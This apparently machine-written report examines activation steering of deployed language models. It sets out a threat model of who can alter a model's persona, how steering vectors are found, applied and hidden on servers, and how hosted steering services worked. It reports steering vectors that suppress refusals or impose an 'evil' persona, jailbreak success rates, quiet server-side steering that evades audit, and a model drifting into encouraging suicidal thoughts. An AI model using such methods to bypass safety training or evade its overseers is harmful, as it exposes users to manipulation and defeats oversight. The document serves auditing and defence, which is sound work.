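# Who can steer a deployed language model: access to activations compared with prompting and fine-tuning

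## How a deployed model's persona is set

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. Companies build assistants on such networks. A model's persona is the character, values and manner that it shows consistently across conversations, such as whether it is chatty or terse, cautious or bold, and how readily it points out that it is only a machine. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical paper on the identity of language models, reserves the word for a stable profile that an observer could recognise again, which excludes many of the roles a model can play. A pirate voice that one user requests for one joke is only a role, but it would be a persona if a boat-hire firm's chatbot used it with every customer.

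Four parties can influence a deployed model's persona: the developer who trains the model, the host who runs it, the operator who builds a product on it, and the user who talks to it. A company with its own chatbot is often developer, host and operator at once. With an open-weight model, a different company may fill each role, because anyone may download and run the weights (the numbers that training fixes). A party can try to change the persona by writing text for the model to read, training the model further, or altering the numbers it computes while it runs. Altering those numbers leaves the prompt and the weights unchanged, but it requires access that ordinary users of a hosted model do not have.

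Much of a persona comes from training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the process in two stages. During pre-training, the network learns to predict a huge body of text. Predicting well what a person in that text will say next requires some model of the person, so the network becomes able to simulate many characters. Post-training then refines one of these characters, the "Assistant", using dialogues between it and a user. The paper distinguishes the Assistant, a character whose lines the network predicts, from the AI assistant, which is the whole deployed system. Marks and his co-authors say they do not know how complete their account is, including whether something other than the character ever drives behaviour. A threat model can leave that question open, but it needs the distinction between character and system, because someone can change the system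 people talk to without changing the network.

Post-training also holds the character in place rather weakly. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three open-weight models of 27 to 70 billion parameters and found that some conversations pull a model out of its default character, including those with emotionally vulnerable users and those that press the model to reflect on its own processes. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged suicidal thoughts, although nobody had tampered with the model. A changed persona alone is therefore weak evidence that somebody has intervened.

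Choices made at deployment also shape a model's persona. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) treats a chatbot's persona as the result of a sequence of design choices, from the selection of training data through fine-tuning to the system prompt and decisions about what the user sees.

### From a user's message to the reply

Hugging Face, a company that distributes open-weight models and software for running them, gives an example in its documentation page *Chat templates*. An operator's system prompt, an instruction that comes before the conversation, describes a friendly chatbot who always talks like a pirate. A user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The serving software, which runs the model on the host's machines, receives the system prompt and the question as a list of two messages, each labeled with its role.

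The model continues a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments that a program called a tokenizer splits text into. The serving software therefore applies a chat template, a set of rules for joining the list of messages into one sequence and placing control tokens between them to mark who is speaking. Many templates also add a marker at the end that opens the assistant's turn. Without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of answering. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B come from the same base model, but their templates use different control tokens, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse.

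A template can also add ordinary words. An appendix to *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) shows that the template for Dream-7B inserts the system message "You are a helpful assistant". The model then reads an instruction about its character that neither the operator nor the user wrote.

Next comes the computation. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, set out its stages:

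1. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that also carries the token's position.
2. The vectors pass through a stack of layers (32 of them in Llama 3.1 8B). Each layer reads the running vector at each token position and adds its own result to it. This running vector is the residual stream, and its value at one position after one layer is an activation.
3. After the last layer, an unembedding step turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities for the next token.

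The serving software then draws a token. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is, and the top-p setting limits it to the most probable candidates. The software appends the token to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a token that marks the end. Here the reply begins "Matey, I'm afraid I must inform ye that humans cannot eat helicopters."

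The host controls much of this. By default, the open-source serving program vLLM applies the sampling settings that the model's creator recommends, according to vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* page. The host can turn that off with one option at launch. Another option, listed in Red Hat's *vLLM server arguments*, lets the host specify its own chat template.

A party can intervene on this path through the text, the weights or the activations. The text is everything that enters the token sequence: the system prompt, the user's message, earlier turns and whatever the template adds. Every layer applies the weights in every conversation, and fine-tuning, a further round of training, changes them. The model computes activations afresh for each token, and code in the serving software, called a hook, can read or change them during a run. Sampling settings also affect a model's manner, but they only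 affect how the next token is drawn after the model has computed its probabilities.

### Adding a vector to the residual stream

Activation steering means changing activations while the model runs so as to change its behaviour, with the weights left as they are. In its simplest form a hook adds a fixed vector:

r′ = r + λv

Here r is the activation at a chosen layer and token position, v is the steering vector, λ sets the strength, and r′ is the result. Mishra and colleagues define steering this way, adding λv at every token position. The remaining layers then process the changed activations and produce the next-token probabilities (*Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, 2026). A positive λ pushes the model towards the trait and a negative λ away from it.

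The usual recipe for v is the difference of means. An experimenter collects one set of prompts on which the model shows the trait and a contrasting set on which it does not, runs the unaltered model on both, records the activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other:

v = (mean of r with the trait) − (mean of r without the trait)

To see why this works, suppose that an activation had two numbers instead of several thousand, and that the trait is talking like a pirate. Three pirate prompts give the activations (4, 1), (5, 3) and (3, 2), with a mean of (4, 2). Three ordinary prompts give (1, 2), (0, 1) and (2, 0), with a mean of (1, 1). The steering vector v is the difference between the means, (3, 1). An activation's pirate score is three times its first number plus its second, which measures how far it lies in the direction of v. The ordinary mean scores 4 and the pirate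 mean scores 14. A new, ordinary question gives the activation (1, 3), which scores 6.

| Strength λ | New state r′ | Score in the direction of v |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−2, 2) | −4 |
| 0 | (1, 3) | 6 |
| 0.5 | (2.5, 3.5) | 11 |
| 1 | (4, 4) | 16 |
| 3 | (10, 6) | 36 |

At λ = 0.5 the state has crossed the midpoint between the two means, which is 9, and at λ = 1 it is beyond the mean for the pirate prompts. The second number has also risen, because the two sets of prompts happened to differ there too. If that number tracked reply length, the steered model would give longer replies as well as talking like a pirate, even though nobody had asked for longer replies. At λ = 3 the state is far from any that the six prompts produced, and the later layers have to process a kind of vector they weren't trained to handle.

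The method became popular through Activation Addition, which needs only one pair of prompts. In one experiment in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2025), the vector was the activations for the word "weddings" minus those for a blank space. Adding it at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, a small and now old model, raised the share of completions about weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. A later variant, Contrastive Activation Addition, averages the difference over many pairs and adds the vector at every position during generation, according to the survey of methods in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). Neither method needs any training. Researchers have since used the same kind of contrast to make persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy.

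### What the chat template does to a model's account of itself

*As a Language Model* (Maczan, September 2026) studies text, weights and activations together. It tests eight open-weight models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, each in a base version and a post-trained "instruct" version. The instruct versions ran both with and without their chat templates, and the base versions ran on plain text. Ten of the prompts invited the model to talk about itself, for instance by describing what happens computationally as it generates a response, and each model answered each prompt ten times. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.8, then judged whether each reply contained a disclaimer ("I'm just an AI") and whether it claimed an experience ("I feel").

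| Voice | Base model | Instruct model, no template | Instruct model, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| Claims of experience | 5.5% | 15% | 1% |

The middle and right-hand columns come from the same weights. The disclaimer rate differs by 41 points between a base model and the same model in its usual chat form, and 17 of those points appear only when the template is used. The change was in the same direction in all eight models.

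Maczan then looked for the disclaimer voice in the activations of three of the models. He computed a difference-of-means vector at the middle layer, using activations from when the model was disclaiming and when it was not, and added it at every generated token with a strength of 2. Without any template, the vector raised the disclaimer rate from 33% to 53% in Llama 8B (52% with the template alone), from 52% to 75% in Gemma 9B (75% with the template), and from 28% to 50% in Qwen 7B (40% with the template). For this one habit of speech, adding the vector could therefore replace the template.

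Steering strength had much the same effect as in the toy case. With the template on, the three models together disclaimed in 54% of replies before steering. This figure hardly changed at strength 1. At strength 2 it rose to 77%, with under 1% of replies broken. At strength 3 it fell to 65%, with 15% broken, and at strength 6 every reply was broken and none contained a disclaimer.

Some of this evidence is weaker than the averages suggest. As a control, Maczan added random vectors of the same length. These had little effect on Llama and Gemma but cut Qwen's disclaimer rate by 25 points, which he can't explain. Subtracting the real vector cut Qwen's rate by only 10 points, so that drop is not evidence of the vector's effect, although the 30-point rise from adding it still is. The work has a single author and relies on a single judge model, which he checked against 87 hand-labelled replies.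 It tests only open models with at most 9 billion parameters. The vector also reproduces only part of the template's effect. Using the vector to reduce disclaimers left the "I feel" voice mostly unchanged, whereas the template changes both.

The 17 points show that a model's account of itself can depend on formatting that the user never sees and the host can replace. They do not measure a likely attack, because a host would rarely serve a chat model with no template at all. A record of a deployed persona should include the template along with the weights and the system prompt.

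### What a threat model states

A threat model describes who might act, with what access, to what end, and who would notice. Security specialists have long written threat models for software. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), from the US standards institute NIST, brings a similar structure to machine learning, classifying attacks by the stage of the system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, objectives, capabilities and knowledge. These categories cover most of what is needed for a persona. A persona's threat model should also list who would notice a change in character, because the same change can be made in different places, and different people can inspect each one.

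A shopping assistant could be made to flatter customers into spending more through either its system prompt or a steering vector, and customers might get much the same replies either way. If the operator put the instruction to flatter in the system prompt, the host could find it by reading the prompt. If an engineer at the host added a steering vector instead, the operator's prompt and the developer's weights would both be unchanged.

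To write the threat model, a reviewer first lists the access each kind of control needs, from an ordinary chat window up to write access, which is permission to change activations as well as see them. The reviewer then asks whether a prompt could have had the same effect, since an attack that any user could type is a different threat from one that needs a hook into the model's activations. Next, the reviewer measures how much each method changes the persona and compares steering with fine-tuning, the obvious alternative for anyone who holds the weights. The reviewer needs these results before working out who can use each kind of access in practice and how to check whether somebody has altered the served model. The answers determine what an auditor of the persona must be able to see and change, and under what rules the host or developer should allow it.

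## List the access that each kind of control needs

Every method of changing a deployed persona requires access that somebody grants or fails to guard. The table below lists the kinds of access, from what any customer has to possession of the model itself. An API is an interface through which a program sends requests to a model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that fine-tuning can produce and that the server loads alongside the original weights.

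| Access | What it takes | Who normally grants it | Record it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| User prompt | A chat window or an API key | Operator | The text, in the conversation log |
| System prompt | Control of the messages a product sends to the model | Host, to the operator | The text, in the operator's code and in each request |
| Sampling settings | Fields in the request, such as temperature | Host | The values, in the request or the server's defaults |
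| Token probabilities | An option that returns them with the reply | Host | The option, in the request |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Training examples and a service that trains on them | Developer or host | The examples, a job record, and new weights or an adapter |
| Reading activations | A server that copies activations out during a run | Host | A launch setting or plug-in, and any saved files |
| Writing activations | A hook that changes activations during a run | Host | Hook code, plus a vector in a configuration file or a request |
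| Holding the weights | A copy of the files and the hardware to run them | Developer | A download or a contract, and nothing about later use |

The last column lists what exists when the request or training job runs. Whether anyone can look it up later depends on what the operator and host keep.

Security testers would call the first three rows black-box access, which means sending inputs and seeing outputs. Token probabilities, a fine-tuning service and a view of some activations count as grey-box access. Anyone who holds the weights has white-box access, which means they can see all activations, logits and gradients (which measure how the output would shift if an internal number changed) and can change internal states.

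The order is approximate because a customer of a fine-tuning service changes the weights without seeing any activations, and a visitor to a research website can steer an open-weight model without having a copy. Someone who downloads Llama 3.3 70B can do everything in the table to their own copy but gains no new control over the copy that answers a shop's customers. A threat model should therefore list access to the deployed copy separately from access to the same weights elsewhere.

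The list includes access to token probabilities, which doesn't steer the model but lets a tester see a shift in persona that sampled replies might hide. If the chance that a reply opens with a disclaimer rises from 1% to 10%, a tester who reads ten replies still has about a one-in-three chance of seeing no disclaimer, whereas one who can read the probabilities sees the rise immediately.

Hosts can read activations more easily than they can write them. vLLM's *Extract Hidden States* gives a launch command in which the host names the layers to record, and the server saves those activations to files. Because the setting is part of the launch command, a customer can't turn it on from outside. ProjectDMX's *Beyond Hidden States*, which promotes a rival tool, points out that the documented method saves activations only for the prompt's tokens. A host could get round that by sending a finished reply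 back in as part of a new prompt. Very large models take more engineering. Goodfire, which builds tools for studying models' internals, describes in *Interpretability Infra at Frontier Scale* making its own version of an inference server to collect activations from Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model with a trillion parameters.

*vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) says that vLLM as shipped gives a host no way to modify activations, and it offers an IBM plug-in that does. The paper says the same about reading activations, but the extraction feature has made that claim out of date. vLLM supports adapters without a plug-in, and the release notes for *v0.29.0* list new controls for managing them but no steering feature. An operator can therefore put a fine-tuned persona into production by a standard route, but a steered one requires getting extra software onto the server first.

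### Finding a vector

The difference-of-means recipe needs contrasting prompts, which anyone can write, and read access to the model or an identical copy. Choosing a layer then takes trial and error.

Ramp, a company that sells corporate cards, built a public playground called Steer, in which a user names a concept and then talks to a model steered towards it. Ramp Labs recounts that the first model, Qwen 2.5 7B, would put half a sentence of Chinese into an English reply when pushed hard towards "pizza". The engineers had also tuned three steering strengths on the concept "Ramp", but these failed on other concepts. When they moved to Gemma 3 27B, which was more sensitive, they had to choose the layers and strengths again.

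ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026) summarises the search that followed, in which Ramp tested eight sets of layers, five strengths, four concepts and eight prompts. A language model judged the 1,280 outputs. Steering five widely spaced layers produced no broken replies even at the highest strength, 0.75, while steering a block of twelve late layers at 0.55 broke 83% of replies. Early layers seemed to handle grammar and late ones word choice, so steering either damaged the language before it changed the ideas. Because the sweep was small and judged by a model, the exact layers are only a working default for Gemma.

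Computing a steering vector requires only read access to the model's activations, but testing whether it works also requires write access, at least on a test copy. A rented machine is enough to do both with an open-weight model, while work on a closed model has to happen inside the developer's systems or through an interface that the developer provides.

A catalogue of features can replace the contrast data. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to break activations down into many "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept, such as conciseness. Training it requires reading a great many activations, but this only has to be done once. A customer can then pick a feature by its label. Goodfire's *Quickstart* describes three ways to pick features on Ember, the company's steering service: search the labels, compare two sets of example conversations,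 or describe the wanted behaviour and let the Auto Steer tool choose the features and their strengths.

### Applying it on a shared server

For one user on one machine, the hook, the strength and the choice of token positions take a few lines of code. A commercial server is more complicated because it runs several customers' requests through the model together in a batch. vLLM-Lens, a vLLM plug-in from a UK government software account, handles the batch roughly as follows.

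1. Customer B's request arrives with a vector, a layer and a strength in an extra field. The plug-in takes them out and passes them to the process that runs on each graphics processor (GPU).
2. vLLM packs B's tokens together with other customers' tokens. Suppose that A's request fills positions 0 to 39, B's fills 40 to 99 and C's fills 100 to 119.
3. The plug-in reads vLLM's own record of where each request starts and ends, and adds the vector at positions 40 to 99 only.
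4. The later layers process all 120 positions. A and C get ordinary replies, and B gets a steered one.

If the plug-in got a boundary wrong, B's vector would alter someone else's conversation. A host may also split each layer of a large model over several GPUs, and every GPU must then apply the change. vLLM-Lens supports this, but *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) names two open-source steering libraries that do not yet.

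Who can use a steering vector and what record it leaves depend on whether it is specified in the request or on the server. In vLLM-Lens, the vector is part of the request. If a host installs such a plug-in and forwards customers' extra fields without checking them, everyone with an API key can write to the model's activations, perhaps without the host intending it. Ko and colleagues keep the steering method, strength, layers and vector location in a configuration file on the server, though a single request can override them. One edit to that file could steer every conversation while the requests looked normal.

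Steering slows generation modestly. In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) timed steering inside vLLM, using a model of 1.5 billion parameters on one GPU. Steering a single layer reduced tokens per second by about 10% for short outputs and 4% for long ones. Steering all 28 layers reduced them by 12% and 6.5%. They used vectors of zeros so that steered and unsteered outputs would be equally long. A real vector requires the same arithmetic, but the slowdown could differ for a larger model on several GPUs.

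### Different people can find and apply a vector

Ko and colleagues divide the work into building, probing and programming. A developer first experiments on the model, without vLLM, to find which internal states matter, then writes a configuration file and loads it on the server. Ko and colleagues expect developers to share these files. Xu and colleagues already distribute a library of ready-made vectors for eight kinds of use, including controlling refusals, emotional tone and personality.

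Whoever applies a steering vector needs its numbers, the layer to apply it to and a workable strength. They don't need the contrasting prompts, and they may not know well what the vector does, because all they have is a list of numbers and a label someone gave it. Xu and colleagues apply a happiness vector to a model responding to a user's request to comfort Alice, whose dog has died. The output describes losing a pet as "a very special and joyful occasion". The label was accurate, but it would not have warned an operator who only wanted a more cheerful assistant. Another of their vectors changes the model's answer when asked if it would like to be President of the United States, from saying it is just an AI without personal desires to saying yes and mentioning its leadership skills.

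A threat model therefore needs separate entries for finding a vector and loading it. An outsider with no access to a company's servers can prepare a vector for the open-weight model the company runs, and a member of the host's staff who could never have found the vector can load it. Because a vector is specific to one model and one place within it, the outsider has to know which model the company uses and have a copy to experiment on. With a closed model, an outsider normally has no such copy.

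### What has to be copied

Someone who finds a steering vector has to hand over only a small amount of data. In Llama 3.3 70B, for example, the residual stream has 8,192 numbers at each token position, so one steering vector stored at 16 bits (two bytes) per number takes 16,384 bytes, or 16 KiB.

An adapter for the same model is much larger. The usual kind represents the change to each weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with m inputs and n outputs, an adapter of rank r stores r × (m + n) numbers. Each of the model's 80 layers has seven such matrices, and their inputs and outputs add up to 161,792. At rank 16 the total is

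16 × 161,792 × 80 ≈ 207 million numbers,

or about 414 MB at two bytes each. The full weights, some 70.6 billion numbers, take about 141 GB.

| What someone copies | Size | Transfer time at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|
| One steering vector | 16 KiB | About a thousandth of a second |
| Rank-16 adapter on all linear layers | 414 MB | 33 seconds |
| Full weights | 141 GB | A little over 3 hours |

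The adapter is about 25,000 times the size of the vector, and the weights are more than 8 million times as large as the vector. A separate vector for each of the 80 layers would total only 1.3 MB. A single vector written as text takes roughly 22,000 characters, so it fits in an email or an API request. A host that watches for large outgoing transfers has a fair chance of noticing someone taking the weights, but almost no chance of noticing a vector sent in or out. Someone who has the contrasting prompts and a copy of the model can also recompute the vector instead of stealing it.

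So keeping vectors secret is a poor defence, and the host has to guard write access instead. A stored vector has no effect until a hook adds it to the activations. The hook is also fairly small (vLLM-Lens installs from a file of about 300 kB), but it has to run inside the serving software, where somebody with access to the host's machines can look for it. Checking the weight files would not reveal it. *Implementing activation steering* mentions a way to avoid the hook by changing a bias, a constant that some parts of a network add to their output, so that the model adds the vector itself. This edits the weights, so comparing them with the developer's original files would reveal the change.

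### Services that have let outsiders steer

The public could first use a steered commercial model in May 2024, when Anthropic's website offered a version of Claude 3 Sonnet in which the company had turned up a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. The model was available for about 24 hours (Willison, 2024). Asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* says the company added no system prompt and did no fine-tuning. Visitors could only type into an ordinary chat window, which is the access in the first row of the table. Anthropic chose the feature and set its strength, using the access in the seventh row.

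Anthropic also invited developers to apply for a "Beta Steering API", which would let them adjust a subset of Claude's features. In the sign-up form, applicants agreed not to use it in production systems or customer-facing apps, and not to use steering to "cause harm or bypass Claude's ethical training". They also agreed that Anthropic could monitor their use and revoke access for any reason. The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future* reported the offer at the time. The form is undated, and it is unclear how many developers were accepted or whether the programme still exists.

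Goodfire went further with Ember, which it opened in December 2024 for two open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. Ember was a steerable endpoint, a hosted interface that lets an outside party apply steering without receiving the weights. Goodfire named the retailer Rakuten and two AI-testing organisations, Apollo Research and Haize Labs, among Ember's first users. A customer chose features, set their strengths, saved the result as a small text file and sent it with each request. Customers could also make edits conditional, for example by having the model joke only when its pirate features were active, or by stopping the reply if those features became too strong.

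Goodfire moderated the service by removing features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and by filtering what users sent and what the model returned. Safety researchers who wanted to study the removed features could apply by email, and Goodfire said it would evaluate each request carefully. It published no figures on how well these measures worked.

The first measure depends on labels. Goodfire could remove a feature from its catalogue because it had some idea what the feature represented. The moderation also concerned harmful subject matter and allowed large changes of character, which were part of the product. Goodfire's *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering* demonstrated "Conscious Llama", a model steered with several features to discuss consciousness in depth, which the unsteered model does not do. The same post suggested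 a customer service agent that offers bigger discounts when the model detects an angry customer. An operator's users would have had no way of knowing that steering caused either change. Because the models were open-weight, someone whom Goodfire turned away could also have downloaded Llama and steered it without any filter.

Goodfire had withdrawn the public service by February 2026. That month, it announced in a notice at the top of the same post that it had deprecated its demonstration interface and API, but it gave no reason.

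### Hosted steering today

Anyone can still steer an open-weight model over the internet through Neuronpedia, a free platform for interpretability research. A visitor chooses a model, picks a feature and moves a slider, and the site shows the ordinary and steered replies side by side. According to Neuronpedia's *Steering*, users who sign in can also upload their own vectors, giving the model, layer, hook and default strength. The API accepts up to 240 steering requests an hour. The page doesn't mention any screening of uploaded vectors, and Goodfire's method of filtering by label would be hard to apply to them, since an uploaded list of numbers has no trustworthy label.

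The software behind the site is also public. Lin (2026) released it in August and describes it in *Introducing: interp-engine*. It builds on vLLM and can read and change activations at 34 kinds of location in a model. Lin reports that it runs nearly as fast as a production server on his own benchmarks. A host that wants to offer steering, or an engineer who wants to add it quietly, no longer has to write the difficult parts of the code.

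The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US research service developed by Northeastern University, gives outsiders the widest access. It hosts open models, including several sizes of Llama 3.1 and versions of DeepSeek-R1. NDIF's *Get Started* offers researchers a free key for reading and altering a model's internals remotely. They write experiments with NNsight, a programming library introduced along with the service in *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024), and can insert their own calculations at a chosen layer. NDIF runs each experiment on a shared copy of the model and returns the results, but the weights never leave the host.

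An attacker with no GPU can use either service to prepare by finding a steering vector and testing what strength to apply, provided that the target chatbot runs on a model the service hosts. Neither service gives the attacker control over the company's chatbot itself, because both run their own research copies of the models.

No closed frontier model appears to offer steering to the public now, though the evidence is indirect. NDIF says that ordinary commercial APIs give no access to model internals. The blogger Sean Goedecke writes that people who use a model through an API lack the activations they would need, and that only OpenAI could find or expose steering vectors for GPT-5.5. He suspects the large laboratories see little reason to do so because they can train a model to behave as they wish. The only known offer on a closed model, the Beta Steering API, was a limited preview, and its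 current status is unknown. A reviewer can therefore assume that a closed model's developer and any host it has licensed have write access, and should ask both whether they have granted it to anyone else.

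## Test whether a prompt could have the same effect

Researchers often steer a model to show how easily its safety training fails. In April 2026, Mishra and colleagues argued that such a result doesn't by itself show that users could cause the same failure with a prompt. They proved that, with probability one, steering puts a model into an internal state that no prompt can produce. Their proof extends an earlier one about unsteered models.

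### Different prompts produce different activations

A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that two different prompts almost surely give different activations at the last token. This seems surprising because several of a language model's operations discard information. Normalisation, for instance, rescales vectors, so a short vector and a long one can come out the same.

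1. Take two different prompts and measure the squared distance between their last activations. This distance depends on the model's weights, and it is a real-analytic function of them, which means an extremely smooth one.
2. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, much as a curve drawn on paper has no area. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one setting of the weights that separates the two prompts, so the distance is not zero everywhere.
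3. Training starts from random weights, which have zero probability of landing on a set with no volume. Each training step can stretch or bend the space of possible weights but doesn't flatten any solid region of it, so the probability is still zero after any finite number of steps.

Someone would have to build an exception deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in real models. They compared the last activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. In a harder test on two small models, they took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each, and again found no collisions among more than 343 billion pairs per model.

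If every prompt produces different activations, someone who has the activations can work out the prompt. Nikolaou and colleagues wrote an algorithm, SipIt, that does this one token at a time. Suppose the vocabulary is a, b and c, and the hidden prompt is "a b". SipIt runs the model on each of the three tokens and finds that only "a" gives the first activation. It then tries "a a", "a b" and "a c", and only "a b" gives the second. A prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens therefore takes at most T × V trials, whereas checking every possible prompt would take V^T.

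SipIt recovered every 20-token test prompt exactly from GPT-2 Small's activations, in 28 seconds on average. It needs the activations at every position of one layer, and it tolerates errors in them smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates. Saved activations are therefore as sensitive as the text that produced them, which matters when auditors ask to see them.

### Why a steered activation almost never matches a prompt

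Only a finite number of prompts fit in a context window. A model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, for example, has about 10⁵¹ possible prompts of ten tokens. The numbers in an activation can vary continuously, so prompts reach only isolated points in the space of activations. Steering moves an activation from one of these points by λv, and Mishra and colleagues ask whether the result can be another point that a prompt can reach.

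In the pirate example, steering moved the state from (1, 3) to (4, 4). Some other prompt could easily have produced (4, 4), because all the activations there were whole numbers. Real activations are more finely spaced. Mishra and colleagues prove that, for three kinds of steering vector, the steered activation almost surely matches none that a prompt could produce.

**A random vector.** The squared distance between the steered activation from one prompt and the ordinary activation from another is a real-analytic function of the weights and the vector together. When the vector is zero, this is the distance that Nikolaou and colleagues studied, which is nonzero for some weights. The combinations of weights and vector that produce an exact match therefore have zero volume.

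In practice, people use difference-of-means vectors, which the first proof does not cover because the model's own weights determine the vector. But the vector is an average of activations, so it is real-analytic too, and the proof needs only one setting of the weights at which the two activations differ. Mishra and colleagues construct such settings by hand. In the simplest, they switch off every layer so that the model outputs only a code for the token's position.

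This second proof assumes that the contrasting prompts vary in length and that no position holds the same token in every prompt of a set. Mishra and colleagues say that all practical sets satisfy this, but chat templates break the second condition because they start every prompt with the same control tokens and often end every prompt with the same tokens too. The gap looks fixable, because the part of the proof that relies on the final token only has to rule out the case where every prompt with the trait ends in one token and every prompt without it ends in another, and a shared template prevents that.

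At one position, an adversary can always make the steered activation match one that a prompt produces, by using the difference between the prompted and unsteered activations as the steering vector. Mishra and colleagues prove that the match almost surely fails at the next token, where steering adds the same vector to a different activation.

All three results concern a fixed vector added at every position, so the theorem covers the usual form of steering but not everything that write access allows. For example, someone with write access could record the activations that another prompt produces and copy them in one position at a time. A prompt can reach those states, because they were recorded from one.

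### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues tested the claim on three small open-weight models: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B. They used two steering vectors, with ten prompts for each. One vector suppresses refusals, and the other is a persona vector that gives the model an "evil" character.

SipIt recovered the prompts from ordinary activations on all three models, but it failed at the first token every time on steered activations because no token in the vocabulary came close to matching. Mishra and colleagues then made it accept the nearest token at each position. This usually returned the original prompt, even at high steering strengths, and running that prompt produced unsteered replies.

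The failure at the first token is limited evidence that no prompt could have the same effect. Only one token contributes to the first activation, so the search at that position tries only single tokens from the vocabulary. SipIt also assumes that the matching prompt is as long as the original, but an attacker could write a much longer one.

To test longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 in-context examples before the question for the model to imitate. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama refused much less often, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. On the other two models, the distance grew only slightly. Mishra and colleagues conclude that examples and steering produce similar behavior in different ways.

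That conclusion goes a little beyond what the experiment shows. The baseline had no added text, and a long passage on any subject would probably shift the activations. The replies were not clearly equivalent either. With 64 examples, one printed reply offers a program to promote a secure network, which is not what the user asked for, and it counts as a success only because it contains no refusal.

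The most useful test for a threat model was a small one in the appendix, in which Mishra and colleagues asked the Llama model to copy out a reply it had earlier given under steering. The model copied it word for word, but its activations did not match the steered ones.

### Success rates under text and under steering

Mishra and colleagues also compared how often a simple text attack and a steering vector stopped models from refusing harmful requests. One model was a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with latent adversarial training, which disturbs a model's activations while teaching it to behave well despite the disturbance.

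| Model | No attack | Text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 0.477 | 0.774 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.397 | 0.981 | 1.000 |
| Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 0.559 | 0.997 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.038 | 0.928 | 0.990 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, adversarially trained | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.910 |

Text and steering attacks both nearly always work on the standard Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so the distinction between them matters little in practice. On the adversarially trained version, the steering attack has a success rate of 0.910 and the text attack 0.000. A reviewer who saw only the steering result would think that users could easily break this version, and would miss the vulnerability altogether if shown only the text result.

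These figures are rough, partly because any reply without a common refusal phrase counts as a success, even if it is useless or harmless. This may help explain why Qwen "succeeds" more than half the time with no attack. The text attack was run on 572 requests, but the steering figures seem to come from a different set, because 0.910 is not a possible share of 572 (520 successes would give 0.909 and 521 would give 0.911). The change of test set may explain the gap between 0.928 and 0.990, but the gap between 0.000 and 0.910 is far too large for that. The 0.000 is also the result of only one text attack, and a better one might succeed.

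### The same state, the same probabilities and the same harm

The theorem gives a probability of zero largely because it compares a finite set of points with a continuous space. A finite set has zero volume, so almost any shift will miss it, even one too small to change a word of a reply. Ordinary computing error can also cause a miss. Mishra and colleagues note that running inputs in a batch alters the activations slightly, so they counted a token as a match if its activation was much closer than the next-best token's. Under the theorem's exact standard, a prompt could fail to match itself when the server runs it alongside different requests.

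The theorem gives no minimum distance between steered and prompted activations. The later layers turn nearby activations into similar probabilities, so a prompt whose activations came close enough to the steered ones would have nearly the same effect as the steering vector. The SipIt tests found no close match among prompts of the same length, but they did not cover the much larger set of longer prompts. Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work.

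The theorem also assumes exact real numbers, while a server stores each number in 16 bits or fewer, so real activations lie on a grid, though usually a very fine one. Coarser rounding, called quantisation, saves memory and in principle makes exact matches more likely. Nikolaou and colleagues quantised the weights of several models to 8 or 4 bits and still found no two prompts with the same activation. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) reports a harsher test, rounding the activations themselves. Rounding to 8 bits caused no collisions, but 4 bits caused a modest number, mostly in deeper layers. Each collision was between two ordinary prompts. For steered states, the evidence comes from a single 4-bit version of Llama-3.2-1B, on which Mishra and colleagues got the same results as before. Rounding therefore weakens the proof more than the practical finding.

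A reviewer can ask for three kinds of match between a prompt and a steering vector:

- **The same state:** every activation is identical.
- **The same output distribution:** the model gives every possible next token the same probability.
- **The same harm:** people are affected in the same way.

If two interventions produce identical states from some layer onwards, they also produce identical probabilities, and therefore the same harm on average. But different states can produce the same probabilities, and different probabilities can cause the same harm. For example, the shopping assistant that flatters customers into spending more might open with "You have wonderful taste" 31% of the time under a steering vector and 28% of the time under an instruction in the system prompt. The states and probabilities differ, but customers overspend in both cases.

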